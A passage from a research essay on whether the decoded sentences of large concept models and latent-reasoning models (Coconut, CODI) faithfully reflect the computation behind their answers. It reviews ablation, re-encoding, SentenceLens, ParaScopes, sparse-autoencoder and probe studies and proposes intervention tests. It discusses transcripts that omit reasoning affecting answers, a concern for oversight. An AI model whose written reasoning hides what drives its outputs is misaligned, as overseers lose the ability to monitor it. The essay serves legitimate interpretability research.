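They tested four kinds of vector. The first two, described earlier, are the copying vectors, which they call "semantic", and the contextual vectors, which are trained to predict the next step. The third is a contextual version with an added contrastive term that draws each vector toward the semantic vector of the same step. The fourth is a hybrid that takes semantic vectors as input and predicts contextual ones.

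Each pair of figures below gives the percentage of correct answers, first with re-encoded inference and then with continuous inference. The last two rows are for ordinary GPT-2 models, one trained to write its steps in words and the other to give only the answer.

| Version | ProsQA (logic) | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K (mathematics) | Blocksworld (planning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 83.6 / 86.0 | 28.5 / 27.5 | 38.9 / 29.6 | 32.9 / 30.8 |
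| Contextual | 91.4 / 92.6 | 35.2 / 37.0 | 39.0 / 37.4 | 70.0 / 70.5 |
| Contextual, contrastive | 79.8 / 81.6 | 40.3 / 35.5 | 37.1 / 38.3 | 76.3 / 80.8 |
| Hybrid | 83.8 / 85.4 | 34.9 / 33.6 | 40.3 / 29.3 | 67.1 / 52.4 |
| Steps in words | 77.5 | 35.7 | 43.4 | 84.3 |
| Answer only | 76.7 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 36.8 |

The clearest result is for semantic vectors on GSM8K, where accuracy was 38.9% with re-encoding and 29.6% without it, a difference of about 120 problems out of 1,300. The encoder's only input is the decoded sentence, so re-encoding keeps the sentence's content and discards everything else in the predicted vector.

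One likely reason is that the model trained on the encodings of real steps. A re-encoded vector is also the encoding of an actual sentence, while a predicted vector contains small errors that the model never learned to handle. If so, converting the vector to text removed those errors without losing anything useful.

That result favors re-encoded inference, but it also means that the transcript of a continuous model can mislead a reader. If the later steps had depended only on the content of the decoded sentences, discarding the rest of the vector would have made no difference, so something missing from the text was changing the answers. A reader might see a correct step followed by a wrong one and blame bad arithmetic, when the cause was an error in the vector that didn't appear in the decoded text.

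On Blocksworld, the contrastive version scored 80.8% with continuous inference and 76.3% when each step was decoded into text and re-encoded. Its vectors may have held something useful that the sentences left out, such as a second possible move, or the decoder may have made mistakes that re-encoding passed on to the next step, but we can't determine which from the scores alone.

The Blocksworld difference is also weak evidence that the two modes differ. The test set has 380 problems, so the 4.5-point difference is about 17 problems, or about one and a half standard errors if we treat the two runs as independent. The GSM8K difference is about five standard errors. Hwang and colleagues evaluated the Blocksworld models every ten epochs over 200 epochs and reported the best test score, which makes small differences even less reliable.

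In the contextual versions, the encoder processes the question and earlier steps again whenever it encodes a sentence, so it can restore information missing from the latest sentence. A contextual model might therefore score equally well in both modes even if its sentences left out a great deal.

### Why equal accuracy doesn't prove equal content

The contextual version without the contrastive term scored 70.0% and 70.5% on Blocksworld in the two modes, or 266 and 268 of 380 problems. The modes could have solved quite different problems, with as few as 154 in common (266 + 268 − 380), so the similar scores don't show that the text held everything the model needed. Re-encoding might remove harmful errors on some problems and useful details on others, leaving the total almost unchanged.

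Even if both modes solve exactly the same problems, they may solve them in different ways. The model still has access to the question at every step, and it may compute the answer from the question regardless of what the intermediate vectors encode.

In one of Hwang and colleagues' examples, the model's answer does not match most of the decoded steps. They asked a larger GPT-2 model, running in continuous mode, why someone who is hungry would go fishing. The options included "have fun" and "catching fish". The first decoded step was about hunger. The later ones were that fishing is common among people who enjoy the outdoors, that people do it for fun, and that they do it often. The model answered "catching fish".

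The decoded steps support "have fun" much better. The vectors may have held more information about food than the sentences decoded from them, and a sentence decoded from one of the model's inner layers suggests this. Alternatively, the model may have answered mainly from the question. In either case, the decoded text doesn't explain the answer. GPT-4o rated the decoded reasoning lower than that of a model that wrote its steps in words, and soundness was the decoded reasoning's greatest weakness.

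### Noise between steps

Hwang and colleagues also tested how robust each mode is to errors. They added random noise to the contrastive version's vectors with a probability of 50%, on GSM8K and CommonsenseQA. In re-encoded inference, they tried adding it to the input vector and to the output vector. In continuous inference, they added it to the predicted vector passed to the next step.

Re-encoded inference held up better on both tasks, and accuracy fell faster on GSM8K, where exact numbers matter. Hwang and colleagues argue that decoding filters out small errors, because if a slightly wrong vector still decodes to the right sentence, encoding that sentence gives a vector without the error.

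This matters more in a long chain. *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification* (2026) calls reasoning stable if the loss stays bounded however long the chain becomes. As a simple illustration, suppose each step adds an error of 0.01 and multiplies the error it inherits by g:

eₜ₊₁ = g · eₜ + 0.01

If g is 1.2, the error reaches 0.26 after ten steps and keeps growing, but if g is 0.8, it never exceeds 0.05. With re-encoding, the error stays at 0.01 for any g as long as the decoder produces the right sentence, because each step then starts without inherited error.

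Re-encoding stops helping once an error is large enough to change the sentence. If "seven" becomes "five", the next step receives a valid encoding of the wrong hour. Such errors can accumulate, as rewording can.

The noise experiment measured accuracy but did not measure how the noise changed the decoded sentences. The researchers could have tested directly whether later steps use what the decoded text says by selecting the cases where noise left the sentence unchanged and checking whether the answer changed. Any change in those cases beyond the normal variation between repeated runs would have to come from something the text didn't show.

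### The cost of passing through text

One objection to always re-encoding is that it takes more computation, even if it makes the transcript a better record of what the next step receives. On Blocksworld, Hwang and colleagues' models used an average of 28.6 billion operations per problem with continuous inference and 52.3 billion with re-encoding. The model that wrote its steps in words used 58.7 billion, so re-encoding eliminated most of the saving from continuous inference.

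The objection is weaker for an LCM whose output people will read. The system has to decode every sentence anyway, so re-encoding adds only one encoder pass per sentence, compared with the 40 denoising steps the diffusion model already runs to produce it. Re-encoding would cause some delay, because the system would have to decode and re-encode each sentence before starting the next, instead of leaving all the decoding to the end.

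The other objection is that text can express less than a vector. If a vector represents two plans for the truck, decoding picks one or blends them, and later steps lose the original alternatives. Hwang and colleagues think that ProsQA rewards a model for keeping several possibilities open. They note that the contrastive term, which ties each vector to a single sentence, hurt performance there, lowering accuracy from 92.6% to 81.6% in continuous mode.

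They suggest a compromise in which an LCM passes its output through text only at critical points. For example, it could re-encode any sentence that contains a figure or a decision and feed the others back unchanged. A reader would then know which sentences showed everything they passed to the next step. But someone would have to choose the critical points in advance, and the hidden details that matter most may be in sentences that look unimportant.

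### Changing the vectors in other latent reasoning models

Researchers have done more direct experiments on Coconut and a similar method, CODI. In both, the model feeds a few hidden states, or "latent thoughts", back into itself as input before it answers. Coconut gradually replaces written steps with latent thoughts during training, while CODI trains a model to compress its written reasoning into them.

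In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) tested whether readable thoughts are evidence of reasoning. Earlier work had converted CODI's latent thoughts into tokens and found the intermediate results of calculations. Aswal and colleagues built a control model that used learned "pause" tokens instead of latent thoughts, so it never fed a hidden state back as input. Correct intermediate results appeared more often in the control than in CODI. Finding a sensible result inside a model therefore doesn't show that the supposed method produced it, or that the answer depends on it.

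They then removed the thoughts at test time. These are the percentages of correct answers with and without the thoughts, for versions of GPT-2 trained on each task.

| Model | ProsQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Pause tokens | 95.4 / 95.6 | 26.4 / 21.4 |
| Coconut | 98.0 / 97.8 | 35.7 / 7.7 |
| Coconut, mixed training | 96.0 / 91.8 | 30.8 / 39.1 |
| CODI | 80.0 / 80.0 | 41.8 / 25.6 |

Coconut's performance depended on its latent thoughts for arithmetic but hardly at all for logic puzzles. This casts some doubt on the idea that latent models do well on ProsQA by representing several possibilities at once in their thoughts, although Hwang and colleagues' model is different.

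A drop in accuracy after removing a vector can reflect an unfamiliar input as well as lost information. The version of Coconut in the third row was sometimes trained on examples from other stages, which use different numbers of thoughts. Without its thoughts, it did better on arithmetic than ordinary Coconut did. Ordinary Coconut may have done so badly partly because it had less training in answering without thoughts.

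Aswal and colleagues used a less disruptive method. They ran a model on one problem, then inserted vectors from that run into a run on a problem with a different answer. If the output moved toward the first answer, the inserted vectors carried information that affected it. On arithmetic, copying all the thoughts together had a strong effect in Coconut and CODI. On the logic puzzles, copying the thoughts had almost no effect, but copying the question's vectors did change the output.

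They also identified the directions within each thought that most affected the loss, and compared changing these with changing the same number of random directions. On arithmetic, removing the important directions lowered accuracy, while removing random ones had no effect. But when they greatly amplified either set, answers changed about equally often. Without the random control, they could have mistaken the effect of any large disturbance for evidence that the important directions held special content.

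On the logic puzzles, amplifying the important directions changed more of Coconut's answers than amplifying random directions did, although the model did not need any of its thoughts to answer. Aswal and colleagues conclude that use is a matter of degree, because a vector can be unnecessary for an answer and still be able to change it.

### Evidence from larger models

In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied Coconut and CODI in models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They showed that a linear map can predict the hidden states of written-out reasoning from the latent thoughts, and described the thoughts as "faithful" encodings of reasoning steps. They then measured how often various changes to the thoughts altered the answer.

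| Change | Answers altered |
|---|---|
| Remove all latent thoughts | 10.7% |
| Keep only the first | 8.7% |
| Turn an early thought toward an answer | 21.5% |
| Adjust an early thought to favor the correct answer | 24.1% |
| Substitute the thoughts from another problem | 2.5% |
| Substitute written reasoning from another problem | 95.0% |

Chang and colleagues conclude that the latent thoughts guide the answer and carry a transferable plan, but their results better support a weaker conclusion. About nine in ten answers stayed the same without any latent thoughts. Substituting latent thoughts from another problem hardly ever changed the answer, whereas substituting written reasoning from another problem nearly always did.

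The targeted edits show that an early thought can influence the answer, but the researchers chose those edits for that purpose. The edits don't show how much the thought influences the answer when it is left alone, and Chang and colleagues don't report random edits of the same size for comparison. In GPT-2, by contrast, removing Coconut's thoughts on GSM8K lowered accuracy by 28 points, so it must have changed at least 28% of answers. How much a model uses its latent vectors evidently varies with the model and the task, so we can't assume a figure for LCMs.

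An LCM's vectors probably matter more to its later steps than these models' vectors do. An LCM learns to match the vectors of real sentences, whereas Coconut has no training targets for its thoughts and learns them only through their effect on the visible text. An LCM's vectors are also decoded into the document itself, so each new sentence has to follow from the earlier ones for the text to make sense. The Two-Tower model's high mutual information scores show that its sentences fit the preceding ones, at least when a person wrote those. But a sentence can fit the topic without depending on the particular fact that a reader takes to be its reason.

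### Replacing a vector with its own text

The most direct test for an LCM is to replace one predicted vector with the encoding of its decoded text and compare the continuations. Let x̂ be the predicted vector, and let r be the change that the round trip makes:

r = encode(decode(x̂)) − x̂

The tester runs the model from the same point with three different vectors:

- x̂, the original prediction
- x̂ + r, the encoding of the decoded text
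- x̂ + u, where u is a random change of the same length as r

If the second continuation differs from the first much more often than the third does, the model is responding to something in x̂ that is missing from the text. If the second and third differ from the first equally often, the model may just be sensitive to any change of that size.

With a diffusion LCM, the tester should use the same starting noise for all three runs, then repeat the comparison with many other starting noises. Running the original vector twice with different noise would show how much the text varies without any intervention.

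Random noise may be too easy a test here, as it may have been for the decoder. A better control would add the change r from an unrelated document, scaled to the right length. If that has as much effect as the document's own r, the effect probably doesn't depend on details specific to this document. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) takes a similar approach with Coconut, perturbing its latent tokens and swapping them between inputs.

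Another useful test would be to shift the vectors of real sentences by the step from English to Spanish, which leaves the decoded text unchanged. If shifting the dispatcher's three sentences this way changed the LCM's recommendation more often than random shifts of equal length did, the model would be using a distinction that the English text doesn't show.

Comparing only the next sentence could miss an effect that appears later. In the dispatcher's document, a hidden detail about the closing time might make no difference until the model decides when the truck should return. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) addresses this problem in latent reasoning models by changing one step and then reading the model's state at several later steps.

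Even if replacing a vector with its re-encoded text clearly changes the continuation, that wouldn't show that the content missing from the text was useful. On GSM8K, the semantic vectors gave better answers after re-encoding, so the missing content was probably error. Tasks with answers that a program can check would show whether the replacement makes the continuation better or worse.

### Editing the text

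The replacement test shows whether the model uses anything besides the decoded text. To test whether the model uses the text at all, the tester instead edits the decoded sentence, encodes the new version, replaces the predicted vector with the result, and checks whether the continuation follows the edit.

Suppose the fourth sentence is "The driver will take the northern road." The tester changes "northern" to "coast" and lets the model continue. If the next sentence still gives directions for the northern road, the model has not used the detail that a reader would think it was following. As controls, the tester could make edits that should not change the route, such as rewording the sentence without changing its meaning or changing an irrelevant detail like the color of the truck.

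The edit should change a claim that the rest of the document neither confirms nor contradicts. If the tester changes "The truck will not reach the bridge in time" to say that it will, the dispatcher's note still gives the times that show it will not. A model that ignores the edit may be reasoning correctly from the note. The replacement test has the same problem, because a model can recover a detail missing from the fourth sentence by rereading the first three.

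The two tests are more informative together:

| | Continuation follows the edit | Continuation ignores the edit |
|---|---|---|
| **Replacement makes no difference** | The text accounts for what the next step uses | The next step doesn't depend on this detail, or can get it elsewhere |
| **Replacement changes the continuation** | The text matters but leaves something out | The next step uses something in the vector other than this detail |

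Only the top-left result supports reading the sentence as a reason for the next one, and only for the details that the tester edited. For example, an LCM's next sentence might reflect a change of road but not a change of hour.

No published study appears to have run either test on an LCM. Hwang and colleagues' comparison comes closest to the replacement test, but they re-encoded every step, measured only the final answers, and had no random control. The experiment described earlier that re-encoded video captions changed an LCM's input rather than its predictions. Barrault and colleagues don't measure how well a continuation follows a user's edit.

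Both tests can be run on public models. Mimir-1.6B provides weights for the Two-Tower design, and Dragunov and colleagues have released trained versions of SONAR-LLM. SONAR-LLM would be easier to start with because it predicts each vector in a single pass without random noise. If the decoder is also deterministic, any difference between two continuations must come from the vector the tester changed.

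## Reasoning that takes place between the sentence vectors

An editing test can show that the fourth sentence influences the fifth, but not how the model gets from one to the other. If the dispatcher's LCM recommends the northern road directly after the note, it may have calculated an arrival time of seven internally. A reader can check that calculation only if the model writes it as a sentence or someone finds it in the network's hidden states.

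### The computation behind one sentence

In Meta's 7-billion-parameter LCM, the contextualizer has 5 layers and the denoiser has 14. The denoiser runs 40 times for each sentence, so each new sentence takes 5 + 14 × 40 = 565 layers in sequence. A token-level baseline that Barrault and colleagues trained has 24 layers and produces a readable token after each pass through them.

This count measures only the length of the chain, and many of the denoising rounds may do little except remove noise. Barrault and colleagues found that extra rounds improved how well a sentence fitted its context, but with diminishing returns.

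The hidden states inside these layers have 4,096 numbers each. They are not SONAR vectors, and nothing in the training requires that SONAR's decoder can decode them. The denoiser converts its last hidden state into the 1,024 numbers of a sentence vector only at the end of each round.

The contextualizer computes a state for every sentence so far, and the denoiser can use all of these states when it produces a later sentence. If the contextualizer combines "leaves at four" with "takes three hours" when it processes the third sentence, the arrival time of seven could influence the fourth, fifth and ninth sentences without appearing in any of them. By contrast, the denoiser keeps none of its own hidden states after it finishes a sentence, so its results can reach later sentences only through the finished vector.

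The contextualizer is therefore the better place to look for unwritten conclusions that the model reuses. But it has only five layers, however long the document is, which limits how many dependent steps it can perform without writing something down.

### Decoding an unfinished sentence

Barrault and colleagues trained the denoiser to predict the clean sentence vector instead of the noise, so each denoising round ends with a complete estimate of that vector. SONAR's decoder could turn all 40 estimates into text, but the decoded estimates would not necessarily be 40 steps of reasoning.

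The 40 estimates are more likely to be drafts of the same sentence than separate steps of reasoning. At every noise level, training pushes the estimate toward the vector of the next sentence. It doesn't push the estimate toward an intermediate step such as "The truck arrives at seven" unless that is itself a likely next sentence.

The early drafts would probably be blends of the possible continuations, because diffusion starts near their average and settles on one as the noise decreases.

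If the drafts changed from "The truck will wait at the depot" to "The truck will take the northern road", the model might have considered waiting and rejected it, or random noise might have caused the change. Repeating the process with different starting noise would help to tell which explanation is right. If half the runs ended with the truck waiting at the depot, the choice in any single run was probably luck.

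Decoding the drafts could still be useful because they may show alternatives missing from the finished transcript. Barrault and colleagues don't report trying this.

### What LCMs have had to reason about

Barrault and colleagues tested their LCMs on predicting the next sentence, writing stories, summarizing documents and expanding summaries, but not on mathematics or logic. They argue that abstractive summarization, which rephrases a document instead of copying from it, requires "some form of understanding and reasoning". That may be true, but a summary contains only the results of this reasoning, not the steps.

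A summarization test on long documents shows how much reasoning can be missing from the decoded sentences. The median document had 295 sentences, and the median reference summary in the shortest condition had 15. An LCM doing this task has to select the important points, but its decoded sentences are just the summary and give no reasons for including one point and omitting another.

The LCM scored 0.628 on an automatic measure of whether the source supports the summary, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.488. On a measure of whether the summary captures the main ideas, the LCM scored 0.196 and Llama scored 0.314. The LCM seems to have stayed close to the source but chosen less important material, and its transcript doesn't show why.

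Barrault and colleagues also give a reason to expect continuous diffusion models to have difficulty with exact reasoning. Token-level models learn to raise the probability of the right token at the expense of all the others, which they say matters for multiple-choice questions, code and mathematics, and continuous diffusion has no equivalent objective.

Hwang and colleagues tested sentence-level reasoning, but their models learned from solutions already divided into steps. A test problem in GSM8K has 4.3 steps on average, with about six tokens in each, and a Blocksworld problem has 9.1 steps. With such short steps, less reasoning has to happen between one vector and the next. An LCM trained on ordinary web pages lacks this guidance, because people leave out steps they expect readers to fill in.

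A model trained on written steps may still do much of its reasoning internally. Hwang and colleagues' answer-only GPT-2 did almost as well on the logic puzzles as the one that wrote its steps in words, so that task evidently needs few written steps.

### A plan in a single vector

The planning experiment described earlier, in which an LCM predicts a topic vector before each paragraph, comes closest to making an LCM output something that would otherwise stay internal. To create the training plans, Barrault and colleagues divided their documents into paragraphs of fewer than ten sentences and had Llama-3.1-8B write a short topic description for each. The LCM also learned to predict a special vector that marks each paragraph break.

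The planning model scored slightly higher on coherence, 2.82 against 2.74. The difference was statistically significant, but only about an eighth of the standard deviation between texts. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a random text from the planning model would score higher than one from the other model about 53% of the time.

The improvement may have come from something other than the content of the plans. The planning model also learned where paragraphs end, and it had extra positions for computation. The pause-token experiments on latent reasoning models, described earlier, show that extra positions can help even when they carry no readable thought. The same Llama model wrote the training plans and judged the results, so its judgments may also have been biased toward texts organized the way it would organize them.

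Replacing a plan with one from another document would test whether the model follows its plans. But even a plan the model follows gives only the topic of the next paragraph. In the dispatcher example, the plan might be "an alternative route for the truck", which shows the decision before the model writes it out but not the calculation behind it.

### SentenceLens

Hwang and colleagues' tool SentenceLens reads a model's inner layers by passing a hidden state directly to the sentence decoder. It resembles the logit lens, an older method that converts a token-level model's inner states into tokens. SentenceLens is easy to apply to their models because the reasoning model, encoder and decoder all come from GPT-2. In an LCM, a tester would first have to convert a 4,096-number hidden state into a SONAR vector, perhaps with the denoiser's own output layer.

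In the fishing example from the previous section, the written steps shift toward fishing for fun, but the model answers "catching fish". Between the third and fourth steps, SentenceLens decodes a sentence at layer 9 that supports this answer much better than the written steps do: "The act of catching fish provides a direct source of food." The same sentence appears at layer 21 but is gone by the final layer, and the written fourth step is that people often go fishing for recreation.

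The model may have reasoned about food internally and left it out of its written steps, which would be a clear failure of coverage. This would also help explain why GPT-4o rated the decoded steps lowest for soundness, because a chain missing its best argument looks unsound. But the reasoning itself may have been poor, since these GPT-2 models answered barely a third of the common-sense questions correctly.

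Hwang and colleagues also observe that correct answers often appear before the written steps end. Their examples are less clear than this suggests. One question asks why someone would take a bus to work, and the correct option is "commute". Before the first step is complete, layer 20 decodes to a sentence about commuting to work, but layers 19, 21 and 22 decode to sentences about traveling, and "travel" is a wrong option. The first written step is about reaching a destination, which sounds most like another wrong option, "get somewhere".

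Another question is what men's hair begins to do with age that causes a receding hairline. The correct option is "fall out", but the model chose "thin out". Hwang and colleagues say the model identified the right answer early and then moved away from it. But the inner sentence they print from layer 4, before the second step, mentions both hair loss and lower hair density, so it also supports the wrong option.

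If enough layers are decoded, at least one will usually produce a relevant sentence by chance. The GPT-2 model in the fishing example has 36 layers and took five steps, which gives 180 inner states to decode. If each had a 2% chance of producing a sentence that supported the final answer, and the chances were independent, at least one would do so 97% of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁸⁰ ≈ 0.97). Neighboring layers are not independent, so the true figure would be lower, but Hwang and colleagues print only a few layers per step and don't report how often the others support the answer.

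The decoder also creates doubt, because it produces a sentence whether or not the inner state represents one. The state may hold only a loose association between fishing, hunger and food, which the decoder turns into a complete claim. Readable sentences decoded from inner states are good places to look for hidden reasoning, but they aren't yet evidence of what the layers compute.

A tester could start by counting how often the inner sentences support each answer option, over all layers and many questions. The tester could then change the state at layer 9 so that it no longer decodes to a sentence about food, and see whether the model still answers "catching fish".

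### ParaScopes and a known answer

In the ParaScopes project, Pochinkov and colleagues predicted upcoming paragraphs from the hidden states of Llama-3.2-3B, a token-level model. The project has an advantage over SentenceLens because they could compare each decoded prediction with the paragraph the model went on to write.

Llama wrote up to a million texts, and the linear map from its hidden states to SONAR vectors was trained on 100,000 examples. The map takes the outputs of the last 12 of Llama's 28 layers at a paragraph break as input. The other method, which copies the hidden states into a run of Llama with a blank prompt, needed no training.

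As baselines, Pochinkov and colleagues gave Llama a blank prompt, either alone or with the first few tokens of the real paragraph. They also had Llama rewrite the paragraph from the whole preceding text. The table shows the average similarity to the real paragraph, measured with a separate encoder, and the share of texts that reached certain levels according to GPT-4o-mini. Dashes mark figures they don't state in their text.

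| Method | Similarity | Related subject | Basic details | Moderately specific details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank prompt | 0.20 | 4% | — | — |
| Blank prompt + 5 real tokens | 0.50 | — | 55% | 17% |
| Blank prompt + 10 real tokens | — | 51% | — | — |
| Hidden states copied into Llama | 0.43 | 43% | 52% | 15% |
| Hidden states mapped to SONAR | 0.55 | 76% | 57% | 3% |
| Paragraph written again in full context | 0.82 | 99% | — | 79% |

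Pochinkov and colleagues conclude that the hidden states contain about as much information about the next paragraph as its first five or so tokens do. With the SONAR method, this information describes the paragraph's subject better than its details.

In one decoded example, the real paragraph was about a poetry conference in Toronto in 2015, but the SONAR version described a poetry conference in Cologne in 2019. The subject was right, but the wrong city and year were stated as definitely as the correct parts. When the researchers copied the same hidden states into Llama, it wrote a template with "[Year]" and "[Location]" in place of the details. The template lost the subject of poetry but didn't invent a city.

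The baselines don't test how well the earlier text alone predicts the next paragraph. The hidden states are taken after Llama has read the prompt and its own earlier paragraphs, while the blank-prompt baselines have none of that text. An article about migraines usually stays on migraines, so a method could predict the next paragraph's subject well just by detecting the subject of the article so far. A fairer baseline would predict the next paragraph's SONAR vector from the vectors of the earlier paragraphs, without using Llama's activations. The same kind of control exposed the weakness of the activation verbalizers discussed earlier.

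In further experiments that address this concern, Pochinkov and colleagues asked Gemma-2-9B for a paragraph on one topic followed by a paragraph on an unrelated one, then copied hidden states from different positions into a blank prompt. Text generated from states just before the break had an average similarity of 0.12 to the second topic. The similarity rose to 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. The states at the break therefore don't just reflect the previous paragraph, although the original prompt included both topics. The result also means that someone who looks for a plan a few tokens too early may find nothing.

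In another test, the researchers combined the early layers from a run about kidney disease with the later layers from a run about monster trucks, and vice versa. Layers 25 to 35 of 42 had the most influence on which topic the blank-prompt copy wrote about, which shows that those layers can determine the topic when nothing else is available. Normally the model can also use the prompt, and the researchers say more work is needed to establish how far these signals cause what it writes.

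They had less success with whole documents. They trained a similar map to predict the SONAR vector of an outline of the text Llama was about to write. Only 54% of the decoded outlines had at least a moderate match in subject, and only 24% shared even minimal details. An outline of an article about *Homo floresiensis*, an extinct human species, was decoded as one about dinosaurs. Llama may not plan that far ahead, or a linear map may not be able to find the plan. SONAR could also be responsible, because an outline of several points is a lot to encode as one vector, and the researchers give no score for outlines that they only encoded and decoded.

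The ParaScopes method could work on an LCM, using a map from the contextualizer's states to SONAR vectors. But ParaScopes was trained on paragraphs that Llama wrote, and an unwritten step such as "The truck arrives at seven" has no text to train on unless the tester supplies it. A program could generate thousands of delivery problems and write the missing step for each one. The map might then learn to solve the problems itself, a risk that is easier to see with simpler probes.

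### Features inside a sentence vector

A sparse autoencoder reads a vector without using the text decoder. It is a network that learns to express each vector as a sum of a few directions from a very long list:

x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant vector, each d is a direction, and almost all of the weights a are zero. Researchers hope that each direction, called a feature, corresponds to something a person can recognize.

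In *SONAR SAEs*, Pochinkov and Darmawan trained a sparse autoencoder for SONAR. It has 131,072 features, of which 64 are active in a typical vector. Training took about 32 hours on a single GPU, so a small outside team could do the same.

To find out what a feature represents, the researchers collected the ten sentences that activated it most and asked GPT-OSS-120B to describe what they had in common. They then gave the same model 12 sentences, four that strongly activated the feature and eight random ones, and had it use the description to sort them. The model described one feature as representing sentences that contain a word for a cat, and it sorted all 12 correctly.

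Suppose the LCM predicts a blend of two plans and the decoder writes only "The truck will wait at the depot." If features for both waiting and a northern road are active, the reader learns about an alternative that the text omits. The autoencoder's reconstruction error could also help test whether a predicted vector is valid. If the autoencoder reconstructs real sentence vectors well but a predicted vector badly, the prediction probably lies off the manifold of real sentence vectors, and its list of features is less trustworthy.

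The evidence for the feature descriptions is still weak. Pochinkov and Darmawan warn that a high score shows self-consistency, because one model both writes and tests the descriptions. The test is also easy. If the description were "sentences about animals", the model could probably separate four cat sentences from eight random ones. A harder test would include sentences about dogs and sentences that activate the feature only slightly.

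In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights. The features were about as interpretable as those from trained transformers, and the standard quality scores were similar. A feature that responds to cats may therefore reflect the words in the input rather than anything the network has learned to compute.

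That objection matters less if we only want to know what a sentence vector contains, since even a random network can preserve the fact that a sentence mentions a cat. It matters much more for coverage, which concerns what the model worked out. SONAR's features describe finished sentence vectors, so to find reasoning between them, researchers would have to train a new sparse autoencoder on the LCM's hidden states and compare it with one trained on an LCM with random weights.

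### Probes for correctness

A probe is a simple classifier that tests for one property chosen in advance. The informal project mentioned earlier used logistic regression to classify texts from their SONAR vectors. Logistic regression computes a weighted sum of a vector's 1,024 numbers and turns it into a probability. Two people spent about four days each on the project. These are the results on examples that weren't used to train the probes.

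| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| Whether a short Python function works | 96% |
| Whether a sentence is grammatical or has its words shuffled | 93% |
| Whether an addition is correct | 76% |
| Whether a subtraction or multiplication is correct | Below chance |
| Facts about the board after a series of chess moves | No better than always giving the more common answer |

The grammar result has the best support because a probe trained on English also worked in other languages. However, shuffled words are much easier to detect than the small errors a decoder might correct.

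The addition result is weaker than it looks because the wrong answers were random numbers, and the probe may have identified some of them by size alone. A reader can tell that "The result of 12 + 15 is 940" is wrong without doing the sum. A better test would use wrong answers that are off by one or have two digits swapped. The scores below chance are also odd, since a probe that detects nothing should be right about half the time. The test sets may have been too small or unbalanced.

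A reliable arithmetic probe could detect a wrongly decoded digit, much as a grammar probe could detect an error that the decoder had corrected. But it would reveal little about the dispatcher's problem, where the model has to combine numbers from different sentences.

For that, a tester could train a probe to find the truck's arrival time in the contextualizer's states. The result would be easy to misread. Suppose that the departure hour can be read from the second sentence's vector as w · x₂, and the driving time from the third as v · x₃. The arrival time is then

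w · x₂ + v · x₃

which is itself just a weighted sum. If the contextualizer had only copied both numbers into one state, a linear probe could add them and report "seven", even though the LCM had never done the addition.

Running the same probe on the original sentence vectors would show whether its success depends on the LCM. If the probe does just as well there, its success is not evidence about the model's reasoning. If it does much better on the contextualizer's states, the model has at least made the arrival time easier to extract.

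The tester would still have to check whether changing the state changes the recommendation. If the probe finds a direction that represents the arrival time, the tester could shift the state along it from seven to five and let the LCM continue. If the model relies on this value, it should now send the truck over the bridge, while after random shifts of the same size it should still recommend the northern road. This result would be direct evidence that a calculation affected the recommendation without appearing in any decoded sentence.
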